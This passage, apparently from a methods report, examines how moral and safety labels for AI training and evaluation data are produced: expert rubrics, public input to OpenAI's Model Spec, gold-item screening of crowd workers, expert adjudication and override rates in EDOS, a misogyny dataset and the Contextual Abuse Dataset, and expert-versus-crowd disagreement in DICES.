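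In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) question the criteria themselves. The experts had been told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had one AI model check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against this requirement and rewrite those that failed, and had a second model review the changes. They changed 44% of the criteria, after which the average score of 13 AI models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

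The 44% may be too high, since the judge was an AI, and Zhu and Lazar had picked the strictest of three. The higher scores also don't prove that the original criteria were bad, because more general criteria are easier to meet. But the Himalayan rubric shows that some of the criticism is fair. It awards points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, a detail that a good analysis could easily omit. The criterion is also inaccurate, because the dilemma describes Alex as the most reliable climber.

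Chiu and colleagues avoid part of the neutrality problem in a separate set of 150 examples. For these, experts wrote criteria for reasoning under a named theory, such as Kant's ethics or utilitarianism, rather than for good moral reasoning in general.

### Asking the public about the rules

Developers can also ask the public what the rules should be. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Without reading the document, each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on value-sensitive topics and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.

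People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They judged particular answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected, so the figure doesn't measure public support for the rules. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the document. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

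OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. A researcher read the responses and drafted changes in one approach, and an AI model did so in the other. The researcher noticed that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, but the AI model missed this concern. Internal reviewers made the final decision, weighing the public's preferences against safety policy, product plans and other practical constraints. They adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, so it could not be sure the new wording matched what they had meant.

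The public therefore had more influence here than over the *MoReBench* criteria, but insiders still made the final decisions. Dissent would remain a problem even if the public made them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that in a similar project, Collective Constitutional AI, the principles that most participants chose would govern the model for everyone, including people who had rejected them. OpenAI likewise focused on participants' shared preferences and left their disagreements for future research.

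A dataset can preserve some of that disagreement. OpenAI has also released CoVal, a dataset for which participants proposed and rated their own criteria for good responses. The company presents it as a tool for studying conflicts between values, not as a set of correct answers. But OpenAI cleaned and combined the criteria first, so someone still had to decide which differences between participants to keep.

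## Expert-set test items and who passes them

Dataset makers use gold items, which experts label in advance, to decide whose labels to keep. This removes workers who click without reading, but it can also remove workers who read carefully and disagree with the experts. The finished dataset usually has no record of either group.

### How the screen works

In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), test questions hidden among the ordinary items made up at least a fifth of each worker's judgments. Workers who got one wrong received an alert. Those who failed more than a fixed share, such as 20%, lost access to the task, and the researchers ignored all their judgments. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) describes a similar filter for toxic comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, with ten gold questions and some checks on whether a worker's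 answers were consistent.

Some dataset makers keep low scorers but give their votes less weight. For two labels, a standard formula sets the weight at ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of gold items on which the worker matched the expert. A worker who matches on 90% gets a weight of 2.20, and one who matches on 70% gets 0.85. If two workers with the lower score call an act "not wrong" and one with the higher score calls it "wrong", the label is "wrong", by 2.20 to about 1.7.

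Excluding workers hides disputes more thoroughly, because the remaining workers agree more often and fewer items look disputed. If experts adjudicate only disputed items, they will never see those to which only the excluded workers would have objected.

### What a pass mark does to a divided population

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an entry test has ten gold items and a pass mark of eight. A careful worker who matches the expert 90% of the time passes with probability 0.93. An equally careful worker whose moral views differ, and who matches the expert 70% of the time, passes with probability 0.38. If these dissenters are 30% of applicants, their share of the admitted workers is

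(0.30 × 0.38) / (0.30 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.93) ≈ 0.15

If the dissenters are also the people who see nothing wrong in skipping the birthday dinner, the screen changes how divided that item looks, although nobody has changed their mind.

| | All applicants | Admitted workers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who call the dinner "wrong" | 70% | 85% |
| Three annotators all agree | 37% | 62% |
| At least four of five agree | 56% | 84% |
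| Majority of three says "not wrong" | 22% | 6% |

A longer test removes more dissenters here, although it would normally be fairer because luck matters less. Dissenters fall to about 10% of admitted workers with 20 gold items and a pass mark of 16, and to about 3% with 50 items and a pass mark of 40.

These figures assume that a dissenter is equally likely to miss any gold item. In practice, the chance of passing depends heavily on which items the experts pick. Suppose dissenters match the expert 90% of the time on most items, like everyone else, but always disagree with the expert on contested ones. If one of the ten gold items is contested, they pass with probability 0.77. With two contested items, the probability falls to 0.43, and with three they cannot pass.

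The test can catch careless workers without contested items. Someone who picks at random between two labels passes about 5% of the time, whatever the items are about. If all ten items are so clear that careful workers of every opinion match the expert 95% of the time, about 99% of careful workers pass, and dissenters still make up 30% of the workforce.

### Who matches the experts

In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) measured some of the other ways real workers differ. Two of the researchers labelled 14,000 tweets relating to seven public figures, looking for hate speech against women. A third, a legal expert on discrimination and free speech, reviewed the labels and resolved the conflicts. The final set contained the 50 tweets they had marked as hateful and 90 of the others, chosen at random.

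Each of 109 crowd workers in the United States labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then labelled another 15 as one of five kinds of hate speech or "not hate speech". The researchers called a worker's agreement with the expert labels "accuracy", but acknowledged that expert labels are not the same as ground truth. The workers also completed questionnaires on their personality, moral identity and attitudes to women. The table shows how their questionnaire scores correlated with the labels over both rounds, on a scale from −1 to 1.

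| Trait | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with share of tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Moral integrity (acting on one's principles) | −0.61 | 0.57 |
| Benevolent sexism (believing, for example, that women need protection) | −0.47 | 0.48 |
| Hostile sexism | −0.17 | 0.13 |
| Moral self (identifying with moral values) | 0.38 | −0.31 |
| Agreeableness | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.35 | −0.43 |

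Agreement with the experts also varied with workers' politics. In the first round, left-leaning workers matched the experts on 70.3% of tweets, right-leaning workers on 62.6% and centrists on 57.5%. If every worker had their group's average accuracy and took the ten-item test with a pass mark of eight, about 39% of left-leaning workers, 21% of right-leaning workers and 13% of centrists would pass. Left-leaning workers, who were 36% of the sample, would then make up about 54% of those admitted.

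The table only partly supports the conclusion that such a screen removes sexists. Workers high in benevolent sexism scored lower, but they labelled more tweets as hateful, so excluding them would mainly reduce false alarms. The correlation between hostile sexism and accuracy was weak and falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in a sample of this size, although hostile sexism is the more obvious concern because a hostile worker might let abuse through.

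Some workers may have scored low because they disagreed with the experts. Hettiachchi and colleagues argue that matching the experts required workers to suppress their own values, which would be hardest for people who insist on acting on their principles. That could account for the moral integrity result. These workers also applied the hate speech label more often, so a simpler explanation is that they had a broader idea of hate speech. Neither explanation has direct support, since the researchers did not ask these workers why they chose their labels.

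Carelessness could also explain some of the evidence. Conscientious workers scored higher, as they would if low scorers were rushing. In the second round, right-leaning workers labelled 68.1% of tweets as hateful, although the experts had put the figure at about 36%. The workers must have applied the label to at least half of the tweets the experts considered harmless. Most of those should have been ordinary tweets, because the researchers had drawn them at random from nearly 14,000, so honest disagreement on that scale seems unlikely. The share of tweets labelled hateful also rose among left-leaning workers, from 28.9% to 45.4%, when the number of options increased from two to six. Five of the six options were kinds of hate speech, so a worker clicking at random would have chosen one of them 83% of the time.

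The accuracy score is a crude measure. A worker who never chose "hate speech" would have scored about 64%, better than the average centrist or right-leaning worker in the first round. Groups with similar scores can also label tweets differently. Men and women were about equally accurate in that round, but women labelled 42.4% of tweets as hateful, while men labelled 31.4%.

A screen based on these scores would therefore have removed some careless workers, some with sexist attitudes and probably some with a different view of hate speech. The study doesn't show how many there were of each. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest using their findings to choose workers whose labels will match the experts', though they warn against selecting by demographics without evidence. But choosing workers by moral integrity or politics would exclude people before they had labelled anything, including careful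 workers who belong to a low-scoring group.

### Workers who learn the expected answer

A worker can pass the test without sharing the expert's view. Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other crowd workers, and most put the client's instructions ahead of their own opinions because they feared losing payment. One said of clients' definitions of hate speech, "Do I think it's always hate speech? No, but uh, you follow the rules". Another had learned from earlier jobs to assume that hate speech must contain something close to a call for violence. Workers would learn what a client expects faster if they received an alert after each failed gold item. The arithmetic above may therefore understate how much opinion a screen removes, because some dissenters who pass will label as the expert would.

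If a client rejects a worker for dissenting, that rejection can also keep the worker out of unrelated projects, because many clients admit only workers with a high approval rate, the share of past work that clients accepted. Hettiachchi and colleagues required a rate above 95%. Klie and colleagues found filters based on a worker's record in 26% of the papers that reported human annotation. They also cite a study by Kummerfeld that found no clear relation between these filters and quality.

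Removing dissenters is reasonable in prescriptive annotation, because an annotator who understands the guidelines but won't follow them is unsuitable, however thoughtful their objection. Contested gold items are useful there because they test annotators on the hard parts of the guidelines.

### When nearly the whole crowd fails

Kirk, Yin and colleagues built EDOS, a dataset of 20,000 Reddit and Gab comments labelled for sexism, and wanted annotators who would apply detailed guidelines. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023) describes how they compared two groups of annotators on 200 gold entries, 57 of them sexist. One group was 176 crowd workers, with seven labels per entry. The other was 19 women whom the team had recruited and trained.

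| Share of majority labels that matched the gold label | Crowd workers | Trained women |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not: sexist entries | 96% | 96% over all entries |
| Sexist or not: non-sexist entries | 4% | (included above) |
| Which of four categories of sexism | 28% | 84% |
| Which of 11 finer types | 14% | 72% |

The crowd majority labeled about 96% of both the sexist and the non-sexist entries as sexist, so its label gave no information about which group an entry belonged to. It matched about 30% of the gold labels overall, only slightly more than if it had labeled all 200 entries sexist.

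A wider notion of sexism could explain some of this, but not all. In EDOS, only abuse directed at women because of their gender counts as sexist, so an insult to one particular woman may not qualify. Even the trained annotators sometimes got this wrong, as when they labelled "This woman is just stupid" as sexist. The 200 entries were also meant to be challenging. But people with a wider notion should still find sexism more often in the sexist entries than in the others, and the crowd's majority did not. A wider notion also doesn't explain why the crowd did so badly at naming the category of the 57 entries that were sexist by the experts' standard, where guessing evenly among the four categories would have been right about 25% of the time.

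Careless clicking fits the category results better. It can't be the full explanation if workers first chose between "sexist" and "not sexist", since random choices would have split the entries about evenly. Workers would also have had to lean towards "sexist", and majority voting would then have magnified that lean. If each worker had chosen "sexist" 80% of the time without reading, the majority of seven would have been "sexist" for about 97% of entries.

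The framing of the task could have produced this lean toward "sexist". Workers hired to find sexism may expect to find it. If the form listed 11 types of sexism and a single "not sexist" option, workers clicking at random would have labeled items sexist more than 90% of the time. This is a guess, because the appendix that reports the test doesn't describe the form, the crowd's instructions or any screening of the crowd. Carelessness combined with framing is the most plausible explanation, and the result is poor evidence that ordinary people disagree with experts about sexism.

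The trained women's score also calls for caution. They had passed a screening test of 200 gold entries, apparently the same ones, so the group excluded anyone who matched the experts poorly. A majority vote also hides individual errors. If all 19 women labelled every entry and their errors were independent, the majority could match about 97% of the gold labels even if each woman matched only 70%.

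Kirk and colleagues had practical reasons to prefer the trained group. Its labels followed the guidelines far more closely, and the researchers could look after the women's welfare and answer their questions. But the women differed from the crowd in training, selection, gender and experience, so the test doesn't show which mattered. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, crowd annotators applied detailed hate speech guidelines quite consistently, so good instructions might have closed much of the gap here too. In EDOS, screening changed who remained before three of the women labelled each entry and experts settled disagreements.

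### Testing attention instead of opinion

Dataset makers can check that workers are paying attention without excluding those who disagree with the expert. The simplest check is an item that states which label to choose, so any careful reader can pass it, whatever they think of the other posts. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) placed three such items in each set of 30 posts and excluded the labels of workers who failed two.

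Clear-case gold items work in a similar way. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which asked people to judge the harmfulness of AI-generated images, included five plainly harmless examples. A worker who always clicks "not harmful" gets all five right, so the researchers also flagged people who chose that answer unusually often. They reviewed flagged workers by hand to decide whether a mistake was reasonable, for instance because the worker had chosen "unsure" or written an explanation. This review matters because an item that seems clear to an expert may be less clear to someone from another background.

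Repeated items test whether a worker gives the same answer twice. A dissenter who says "not wrong" to the birthday dinner both times passes, but so does someone who says "not wrong" to everything. An honest worker can also fail. One person Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed admitted that his answers might depend on his mood.

Filtering workers by response time doesn't require judging their answers. A worker who spends one second on a long post can't have read it. Upper time limits are harder to defend because they can exclude slow readers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) excluded people who took more than 48 minutes. Klie and colleagues found filtering by time in only 3% of papers.

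| Screen | Random clicking | The same answer every time | Careful dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested gold items | Usually fails | Depends on the gold labels | Often fails |
| Clear-case gold items | Usually fails | Fails if the correct labels vary | Usually passes |
| Items that state the answer | Usually fails | Fails if the required answers vary | Passes |
| Repeated items | Fails if there are enough of them | Passes | Usually passes |
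| Minimum response time | Fails if fast | Fails if fast | Passes |
| Agreement with other workers | Usually fails | Can pass | Often fails |

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested methods that judge workers only by their labels, including by their agreement with other workers. They used two datasets whose makers had identified the "spammers", workers whose labels were worthless. Most spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. The methods often removed dissenters instead. Removing more than about 5% of workers pushed the average labels away from those of the genuine workers. They did not test expert-set gold items, but using contested items as gold invites the same mistake, since it also treats disagreement as a sign of poor work. They recommend adding unambiguous test questions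 and information such as working time.

Attention checks may now miss workers who hand the job to an AI tool, because the tool can follow instructions such as "choose the second option". *Whose Assessment of Distress?* banned AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged workers who selected and copied text. Another check is to ask workers for written reasons, which still lets them disagree with one another. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) required reasons for 28% of the preferences it collected in its main phase, but it also had to check for reasons that workers had copied or that an AI seemed to have written.

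Some dataset makers use attention checks but also remove annotators who pass them and disagree with the others. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), annotators judged whether German TikTok comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers excluded one annotator who failed an attention test. They also excluded one who passed, because this annotator had very low agreement with the others on what counted as a negative portrayal (average kappa 0.13). Passing the test made carelessness a less likely explanation, but the annotator may have misunderstood the question or seen the comments differently.

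### What happens to the rejected labels

Outsiders can rarely check such decisions. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their experiment and found only two that were still available with both individual labels and known spammers. When they asked other researchers for unfiltered data, the rejected labels had often been lost.

Published papers often leave out how annotators were trained and instructed. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from published papers. Only 18.7% of the tasks had information on whether annotators were trained, and 34.1% had released guidelines. The model made some errors, and papers may omit steps that were carried out. But a reader who doesn't know the gold items, the pass mark or the number of people rejected can't tell whether high agreement reflects the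 population's views or the screening process.

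## Resolving disputed labels step by step

How much adjudication changes a dataset depends on seemingly routine decisions, such as how many annotators label each item and how much they must disagree before an expert reviews it.

### From the first labels to the final one

Several annotators first label each item independently. The dataset's makers then apply a trigger, a rule that selects the items an expert will review. The strictest trigger selects every item the annotators disagree on. A looser one exempts items on which, for example, four of five annotators agree. Klie and colleagues describe manual review as slow and expensive, and suggest that software can accept items with little or no disagreement.

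The dataset's makers also decide what the adjudicator sees. An adjudicator who sees only the text gives one more independent opinion. Seeing the votes may make the adjudicator reluctant to side with one annotator against four. The annotators' comments can reveal a misreading, such as an annotator thinking the narrator of the birthday-dinner item really was ill. Knowing who the annotators are can help if a dissenter belongs to the group a post attacks, but it can also lead the adjudicator to trust a senior colleague over a new one.

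The decision can come from one expert, a panel, or the annotators themselves in a discussion led by an expert. A panel needs a way to break ties, and a discussion needs a rule for when to end it.

Finally, the dataset's makers choose what to store. Users can see where the adjudicator overrode the crowd only if the makers keep the original labels as well as the final one. If the makers also record the adjudicator's reason, users can tell whether the adjudicator corrected a misreading or rejected an opinion.

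### The rule and the override rate

Where an expert decides the disputed items, the procedure comes down to this rule:

- If agreement reaches the threshold, the final label is the majority label.
- Otherwise, the final label is the expert's label.

Agreement here means the share of annotators who chose the majority label. The expert changes nothing when the rule accepts an item, and may also confirm the majority on an item under review. The override rate therefore has two factors:

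override rate = share of items reviewed × share of reviewed items on which the expert departs from the majority

If an expert reviews 20% of a dataset and departs from the majority on a quarter of those items, the override rate is 5%.

A dataset might contain 1,000 items that each divide people as the birthday dinner does, with 70% saying "wrong" and 30% "not wrong". Three annotators label each item, and an expert decides the label unless all three agree. They agree on "wrong" with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and on "not wrong" with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. About 370 items are unanimous and never reach the expert, including 27 on which all three annotators hold the minority view. The expert reviews the other 630. If the expert departs from the majority on a third of them, 210 labels change, an override rate of 21% across all 1,000 items.

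If each item has five annotators and still needs a unanimous label to skip expert review, only about 170 items skip it. The expert reviews the other 830 and changes 277 labels, overruling the majority at the same rate as before. The table also includes a looser rule for comparison.

| Rule, for 1,000 items that divide people 70/30 | Items reviewed | Labels changed if the expert departs on a third | Minority view accepted without review |
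|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators, all must agree | 630 | 210 | 27 |
| Five annotators, all must agree | 830 | 277 | 2 |
| Five annotators, at least four must agree | 441 | 147 | 31 |

Using five annotators instead of three makes the majority label more reliable. But if an expert reviews every label that isn't unanimous, it also gives the expert more labels to change, because five people all agree less often than three. Dataset makers who add annotators to give the crowd a greater say also need to let labels stand with less than unanimous agreement.

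### What an override rate can hide

The figure of one third was an assumption. How an expert resolves divided items depends on the expert's own view. Suppose one expert considers all 1,000 acts wrong, as most people do, and another considers none of them wrong. The next table gives the number of items whose final label is "wrong".

| Rule | Majority vote only | Expert who always says "wrong" | Expert who always says "not wrong" |
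|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators, all must agree | 784 | 973 | 343 |
| Five annotators, all must agree | 837 | 998 | 168 |
| Five annotators, at least four must agree | 837 | 969 | 528 |

With three annotators, the expert who always says "wrong" overrides 189 majorities, or 30% of the items under review. In each of those cases, two of the three annotators happened to hold the minority view, and the expert restores the view that most people hold. The expert who always says "not wrong" overrides 441 majorities, all of them in line with public opinion. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether an expert agrees with the public.

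The share of labels an expert changes can also look reassuringly low across a whole dataset because most items are easy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items are like the birthday dinner and the other 900 divide people 98 to 2. Three annotators would split on about 63 of the divided items and 53 of the easy ones. If the expert overrides a third of the 63 and none of the 53, 21 labels change, which is 2.1% of the dataset but 21% of the divided items.

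Disputes cluster in real datasets too. In *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny*, Guest, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) report that sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements between annotators in Waseem and Hovy's older dataset of racist and sexist tweets, although only 20% of the tweets were finally labelled sexist. Whoever settled the disputes therefore had far more influence on what counted as sexist than on what counted as racist. Dataset makers who publish an override rate should give one for each topic.

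### EDOS: experts decide

Three trained women labelled each comment in EDOS, the sexism dataset from the previous section. If they did not all agree on whether a comment was sexist, experts decided. For the four categories of sexism and the 11 finer types, experts decided only if no two annotators agreed. The experts were two women among the authors and two of the most experienced annotators.

Overruling an annotator is easiest for an expert to defend when the guidelines already contain the answer. Kirk and colleagues give "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" as an example of sexism, because it presents a belittling stereotype as a compliment. An annotator might see only kindness in it and choose "not sexist". An expert who overrules that annotator is applying the definition of sexism in the guidelines, and the people who wrote that definition made the moral decision.

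The looser trigger for categories keeps many disputes from reaching the experts. Suppose all three annotators call a comment sexist, but two choose "derogation", which covers explicit insults, and one chooses "animosity", which covers subtler ones. The comment is labelled derogation because the majority chose it. Three votes split between two categories always produce a majority, so the experts never see a comment when annotators disagree only over whether it is derogation or animosity. AI systems trained on EDOS often confused these two categories. If annotators also found them hard to tell apart, a two-to-one vote usually decided the label.

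Some labels were still wrong after adjudication. Two women among the authors, apparently the same two who had served as experts, inspected 100 comments for which none of the ten best AI systems had predicted the published label. They judged 24 of the labels wrong. Nine of the 24 were possible grey areas, where more context or a slightly different reading of the guidelines could justify another label. Kirk and colleagues expect a lower error rate in the dataset as a whole, because these comments were unusually hard.

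The paper does not report how the annotators voted on the 24 comments. If all three chose the wrong label, the experts never saw the comment. If the annotators split, the experts chose the label, and two of them later rejected it. Some of the grey areas may have had no better answer, because everyone read the comments without the surrounding conversation.

The paper doesn't give the share of comments that experts reviewed or the share of majority labels they overrode. It also doesn't specify whether one expert or all four decided each case, or whether the two experienced annotators could rule on comments they had labelled. But Kirk and colleagues released the individual labels with an ID for each annotator, so researchers can compare the votes with the final labels and count the overrides.

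### The misogyny dataset: annotators agree in a meeting

Guest and colleagues had six trained annotators label about 6,400 Reddit posts and comments. Each entry went to two annotators in 43% of cases and to three in the rest. They chose labels at three levels of detail and, for most labels, highlighted the words that justified the choice. An entry's annotation became final immediately only if all its annotators agreed exactly, including on the highlighting. The annotators discussed all the remaining entries at weekly meetings until they reached a consensus. A PhD researcher who had developed the categories led the meetings, encouraged discussion and made sure the final labels fitted the definitions.

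Under this trigger, two annotators who agree that a comment is misogynistic but highlight different words must also discuss it. The share of entries that went to a meeting would therefore overstate how often annotators disagreed about misogyny, but the paper doesn't report that share.

The annotators originally applied the counter speech label, used for replies that challenge earlier misogyny, 188 times across 149 entries. One annotator supplied 39% of these labels. After the meetings, only ten cases remained.

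These numbers also show that the meetings sometimes overrode a majority. If each annotator applied the label at most once per entry, the 188 labels on 149 entries include 39 beyond the first on each entry. No entry had more than three annotators, so each could account for at most two of these extra labels. At least 20 entries therefore had two or three annotators in favour of "counter speech", which is always a majority. At most ten of these entries kept the label, so the meetings overrode the majority on at least ten.

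Many of the labels removed in discussion were probably mistakes. Guest and colleagues explain that annotators needed time to distinguish comments that merely supported women from comments that answered earlier misogyny, and the project's definition excluded the merely supportive ones. The figures are good evidence that discussion can greatly change how annotators apply a category, but they do little to show that this discussion suppressed a moral view.

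Guest and colleagues released the original labels as a second dataset, so someone who prefers a broader definition of counter speech can recover the 149 entries and reconsider their labels.

### The Contextual Abuse Dataset: discussion, then one expert

In *Introducing CAD*, Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) used discussion to resolve disagreements in a larger collection of Reddit content, the Contextual Abuse Dataset. Twelve annotators trained for four weeks. Each of the 26,550 entries went to two of them, who read the earlier messages in the conversation before labelling it. They discussed every disagreement while an expert, a postdoctoral researcher, guided them with the codebook. When they had agreed on all the entries, the expert reviewed the whole dataset in one go to make the labels consistent.

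Vidgen and colleagues argue that a majority can be wrong, especially about complicated cases, and that discussion makes annotators think harder about them. In one of their examples, a comment calls the politician Bernie Sanders "a garbage human being", but the rest of it shows that the writer is being ironic. In another, the phrase "orange man bad" looks like an attack on Donald Trump but mocks his critics. They report that such meanings became clear only after repeated review and discussion. Depending on the type of abuse, between 24% and 31% of the labels also relied on an earlier message in the conversation, and the EDOS experts could not have seen such messages.

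In the final review, the expert reviewed all the labels and could correct even those on which both annotators agreed. The drawback is that one person had the final say on every label. The paper does not include the share of labels the expert changed.

With two annotators, the override rate also stops being useful. If one says "abusive" and the other says "neutral", there is no majority to override, so their discussions could favour the same annotator every time without adding to the rate. An override is possible only when both annotators agreed and the expert later chose a different label. For datasets like this, makers could instead report how often each annotator's first label was kept.

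Users can't calculate that figure from what Vidgen and colleagues describe. The researchers don't mention the first labels in the paper or in the notes accompanying the data, and they provide no information about individual annotators. They were more open about later corrections. According to the notes, they changed the categories of 95 entries after publication and released a file that records the changes.

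### Comparing the three procedures

| | EDOS | Guest and colleagues | Contextual Abuse Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labels per entry | Three | Two or three | Two |
| Trigger | Any split on "sexist or not"; fewer than two in agreement on a category | Any difference, including in the highlighted words | Any disagreement, followed by a review of every entry |
| Who decides | A team of four experts | The annotators, with an expert leading | The annotators, with an expert leading; then the expert |
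| Share sent to experts or discussion | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported for the discussions; 100% in the final review |
| Share of majorities overridden | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| First labels released | Yes, with annotator IDs | Yes, as a second dataset | No mention of them |

For two of the datasets, agreement scores allow a rough estimate of the share that went to discussion. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

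share of pairs that disagree = disagreement expected by chance × (1 − kappa)

In the misogyny dataset, 8.1% of entries are misogynistic. If annotators initially used that label about as often, two of them would disagree by chance on 2 × 0.081 × 0.919, or about 15% of entries. A kappa of 0.484 means they disagreed on about 7.7%. A third annotator makes a split more likely, so annotators would have disagreed about whether the entry was misogynistic in about 10% of all cases.

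The same calculation for the Contextual Abuse Dataset uses the label "neutral", which covers 83% of entries and had a kappa of 0.579. Two annotators would have disagreed about it on roughly 12% of entries, or about 3,200. Both estimates leave out disputes about the type of abuse, so the true shares were probably higher. They would also change if annotators' first labels were "misogynistic" or "neutral" more or less often than the final ones. The EDOS paper doesn't give the agreement score needed for a similar estimate.

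Even these estimates don't measure how many of the disputes were moral. All three teams wanted annotators to apply written definitions, so many disagreements may have come from misreadings or unfamiliar rules. Other researchers have since collected new labels for entries from EDOS and the misogyny dataset, so experts can be compared more directly with other people.

### What annotators learn from adjudication

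In a discussion, dissenters learn why their label was rejected. Discussion can also help the dataset's makers find out why annotators disagreed, and Vidgen and colleagues used it to find places where the guidelines were unclear. An expert who decides alone might not explain the decision or find out why annotators disagreed. But consensus requires somebody to give way, and an annotator may do so because the argument was good or because the person leading the meeting wrote the definitions, and the final label is the same in either case.

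Annotators then apply the outcome to the next batch. In the misogyny project, the number of counter-speech labels fell over the first few weeks. Guest and colleagues plausibly attribute this to annotators learning a difficult category. But annotators who lose an argument in the first week may also follow the outcome from then on without changing their minds, as they may after a change to the guidelines. Similar items then get unanimous labels despite the remaining disagreement, so they aren't sent for adjudication and the override rate falls.

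EDOS annotators worked in batches, and the team revised the guidelines in response to their feedback. In a project like this, annotators' first labels are independent opinions only at the start. Dataset makers could publish the date of each label and the version of the guidelines in force, so that users could check whether annotators disagreed less as the project went on.

### How often makers report what they did

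The three papers are better documented than most. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported human annotation or validation. Adjudication wasn't relevant to all of these, since some asked people only to write text. The shares quoted in the first section come from the roughly 200 papers to which it applied:

| Method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
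| Majority voting | 68 | 34% |
| A skilled annotator decides manually | 29 | 14% |
| A statistical model weights annotators by reliability | 2 | 1% |
| Another method | 5 | 2% |
| Unclear or not reported | 92 | 46% |

The true share of manual adjudication could be much higher than 14%, and would be about 60% if all 92 unclear papers used it. Experts also help decide some majority votes, since 8% of papers reported that extra workers or experts broke ties.

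The study's first author read all the papers alone, though in several rounds, and could record only what was in them. Some dataset creators may have adjudicated carefully without mentioning it. The sample also excludes most datasets created for competitions such as SemEval, the series that includes EDOS.

Dataset makers rarely check adjudicated labels for errors. Only 18% of the papers with human annotation reported an error rate, which researchers estimate by inspecting some of the final labels. The samples they inspected were often too small, with a median of 200 items. In one dataset on relations between words in a text, the makers inspected 300 adjudicated items and put the error rate at about 6.7%. Other researchers later inspected every item and found a rate of 23.9%. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

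For moral labels, such a check needs to include unanimous items, because the expert never sees them when only disagreement triggers a review. It also needs more than one inspector. With only one, whether the birthday dinner label counts as an error depends on whether that inspector shares the adjudicator's opinion, so an honest disagreement can be recorded as a mistake.

Klie and colleagues advise dataset makers to publish the individual labels along with the adjudicated ones. Users need both sets of labels and the threshold to calculate an override rate. Small teams that worry annotator IDs could identify people can publish the votes without the IDs. A user who rejects an expert's decision could then use the majority label or keep the full split of votes.

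## How expert labels differ from crowd labels when both are recorded

The few datasets with both expert and crowd labels for the same items cover chatbot conversations, sexist comments, YouTube videos and AI-generated images. Experts and crowds often disagree in all of them, but the experts are stricter in some and more lenient in others.

### Chatbot conversations

The most detailed comparison comes from DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations between people and an AI chatbot. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, of various ages and ethnicities, and had each one rate every conversation. They excluded 19 people for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, while most datasets have three to five.

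The people who wrote the users' messages tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and company policy. A rater who answered "yes" to any question was counted as judging the reply unsafe. Each conversation also has one gold label from in-house trust-and-safety specialists, who write guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. The dataset contains nothing about the specialists' professional or social backgrounds.

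*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the gold labels with the crowd's majority labels. The counts below are approximate because the paper gives rounded percentages.

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% (161) | 30% (105) |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% (14) | 20% (70) |

A sentence in the paper reverses the meaning of the 4%, but the paper's table and Aroyo and colleagues both report it as shown here.

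If the experts' gold labels became final, they would override the crowd majority on 119 conversations (34%), changing about 105 of them from "safe" to "unsafe". The experts agreed with 83% of the majority's "unsafe" labels but only 61% of its "safe" labels.

Only 33% of individual crowd ratings were "unsafe", compared with 50% of the expert labels. The scoring should have made the crowd look strict, because each rater had 16 chances to say "yes" and a single "yes", even a stray click, made a reply unsafe. Majority voting widened the gap, since a reply that 40% of raters find unsafe still counts as safe. Only 24% of conversations had an "unsafe" majority, so about a third of the difference between the experts and the crowd majority comes from how the votes were combined.

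The 34% disagreement rate reflects a sample that Aroyo and colleagues balanced between safe and unsafe conversations. The crowd majority disagreed with the experts on 60% of conversations the experts called unsafe and 8% of those they called safe. If those rates held in a sample where experts found only 5% of conversations unsafe, the two groups would disagree on about 11%, and the crowd would be stricter in most of these cases. The 8% would probably fall too, because most ordinary conversations are more obviously safe than these. Still, neither the size nor the direction of the disagreement in this sample carries over to everyday use.

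### Measuring agreement between two groups

A comparison of majorities treats a 53-to-51 vote like a unanimous one. Wang and colleagues therefore also used cross-rater reliability (xRR), a measure from *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021). Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, explain it as a version of Krippendorff's alpha in which the two raters in each pair come from different groups:

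xRR = 1 − (observed disagreement between the groups / disagreement expected by chance)

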